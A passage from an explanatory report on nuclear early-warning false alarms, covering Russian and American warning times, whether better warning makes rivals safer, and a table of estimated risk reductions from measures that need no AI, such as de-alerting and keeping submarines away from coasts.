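A stricter filter also increases the risk of missing a real attack. The harm from a missed attack depends on what nuclear forces the country would have left. Podvig found that in the mid-2000s, most of the American warheads likely to survive a first strike were on submarines at sea. A country with such forces could still retaliate after an attack, so it loses less by missing one or by waiting for warheads to explode. It belongs near the bottom of the table, where leaders can demand near-certainty and engineers can accept the added risk of a strict filter.

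Russia relied more on land-based missiles than the United States and had less warning. Podvig estimated that two independent sources could confirm an attack on the United States 20 to 25 minutes before impact, but an attack on Russia only 10 to 17 minutes before. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground will want a filter that discards almost no alarms, which means it removes fewer false ones. The countries that most need protection from false alarms are therefore least able to accept a filter that would remove many of them.

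Better warning in one country might still make its rival safer. Marsh thought that when both sides have effective warning, neither has much to gain from a surprise attack, so both are calmer. A Russian officer who could reliably see that no missiles were coming would also feel less pressure to fire first in a crisis. This was the reasoning behind American offers to help repair Russia's system. Podvig accepts that good warning could reduce the pressure to fire first, but thinks the benefit is marginal. A government that believes its warning system will keep a crisis under control may also be more willing to enter one.

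There is too little evidence to say which effect is larger. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* similarly concludes that analysts often do not know whether other proposals, including cuts in nuclear arsenals, would raise or lower the overall risk.

### Measures that need no AI

Some measures reduce the danger of a false alarm whatever caused it. Barrett and colleagues modelled two of them, and the experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues judged three more:

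| Measure | Estimated effect | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | Median yearly risk of a mistaken launch falls from 0.9% to 0.3% | Hard to verify, and one side could break the promise to launch a surprise attack |
| Both keep their forces off alert half the time | Falls from 0.9% to 0.5% | Dangerous if the other side can tell when |
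| A secure communications network for leaders of all nuclear states | Median expert expects 25% less risk of nuclear catastrophe | Some leaders may not use it, or may use it to mislead |
| Every nuclear state reviews its own safeguards against accidental use | 20% less | Does nothing about deliberate use |
| The US president can no longer order a launch alone | 10% less | 8% of the experts thought it would raise the risk |

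The first two estimates cover only mistaken launches by the United States and Russia, while the other three cover nuclear catastrophe from any cause. The forecasters expected smaller benefits than the experts did, at 15%, 10% and 3%. Both groups thought the measures were unlikely to happen soon, and the median expert gave the network and the safeguard reviews a 15% chance each.

Keeping missiles off alert half the time would halve the danger from all five of GAO's alerts, including the three that came from false data, whether or not operators trusted the sensors. The filter in the break-even calculation would cut the number of alerts by at most 32%. This comparison favours keeping missiles off alert, but Baum and colleagues note that high alert also deters attack, and Barrett's model leaves out any effect on the risk of a deliberate war.

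A political promise not to launch on warning would be simpler. Podvig thinks such a promise is useful but not enough, because leaders could reverse it within minutes if the system reported a large attack. He would prefer countries to take missiles off alert secretly and at unpredictable times. An enemy who could not tell which missiles were ready would have to assume they all were, so deterrence would survive, and neither side would have to verify anything. The change would mainly affect land-based missiles, because bombers were already off alert when Podvig wrote, and he counted submarines on patrol as effectively off alert too.

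Podvig doubted that sharing warning data would help in a crisis. The country suspected of attacking could report that it had launched nothing, but the officers who had detected an attack might conclude that the enemy was hiding it. Sharing data would be most useful when relations were good enough for each side to believe the other, and false alarms are least dangerous then. The United States and Russia agreed in 1998 to set up a joint centre in Moscow to share warning data, but had not done so by the time of Podvig's article.
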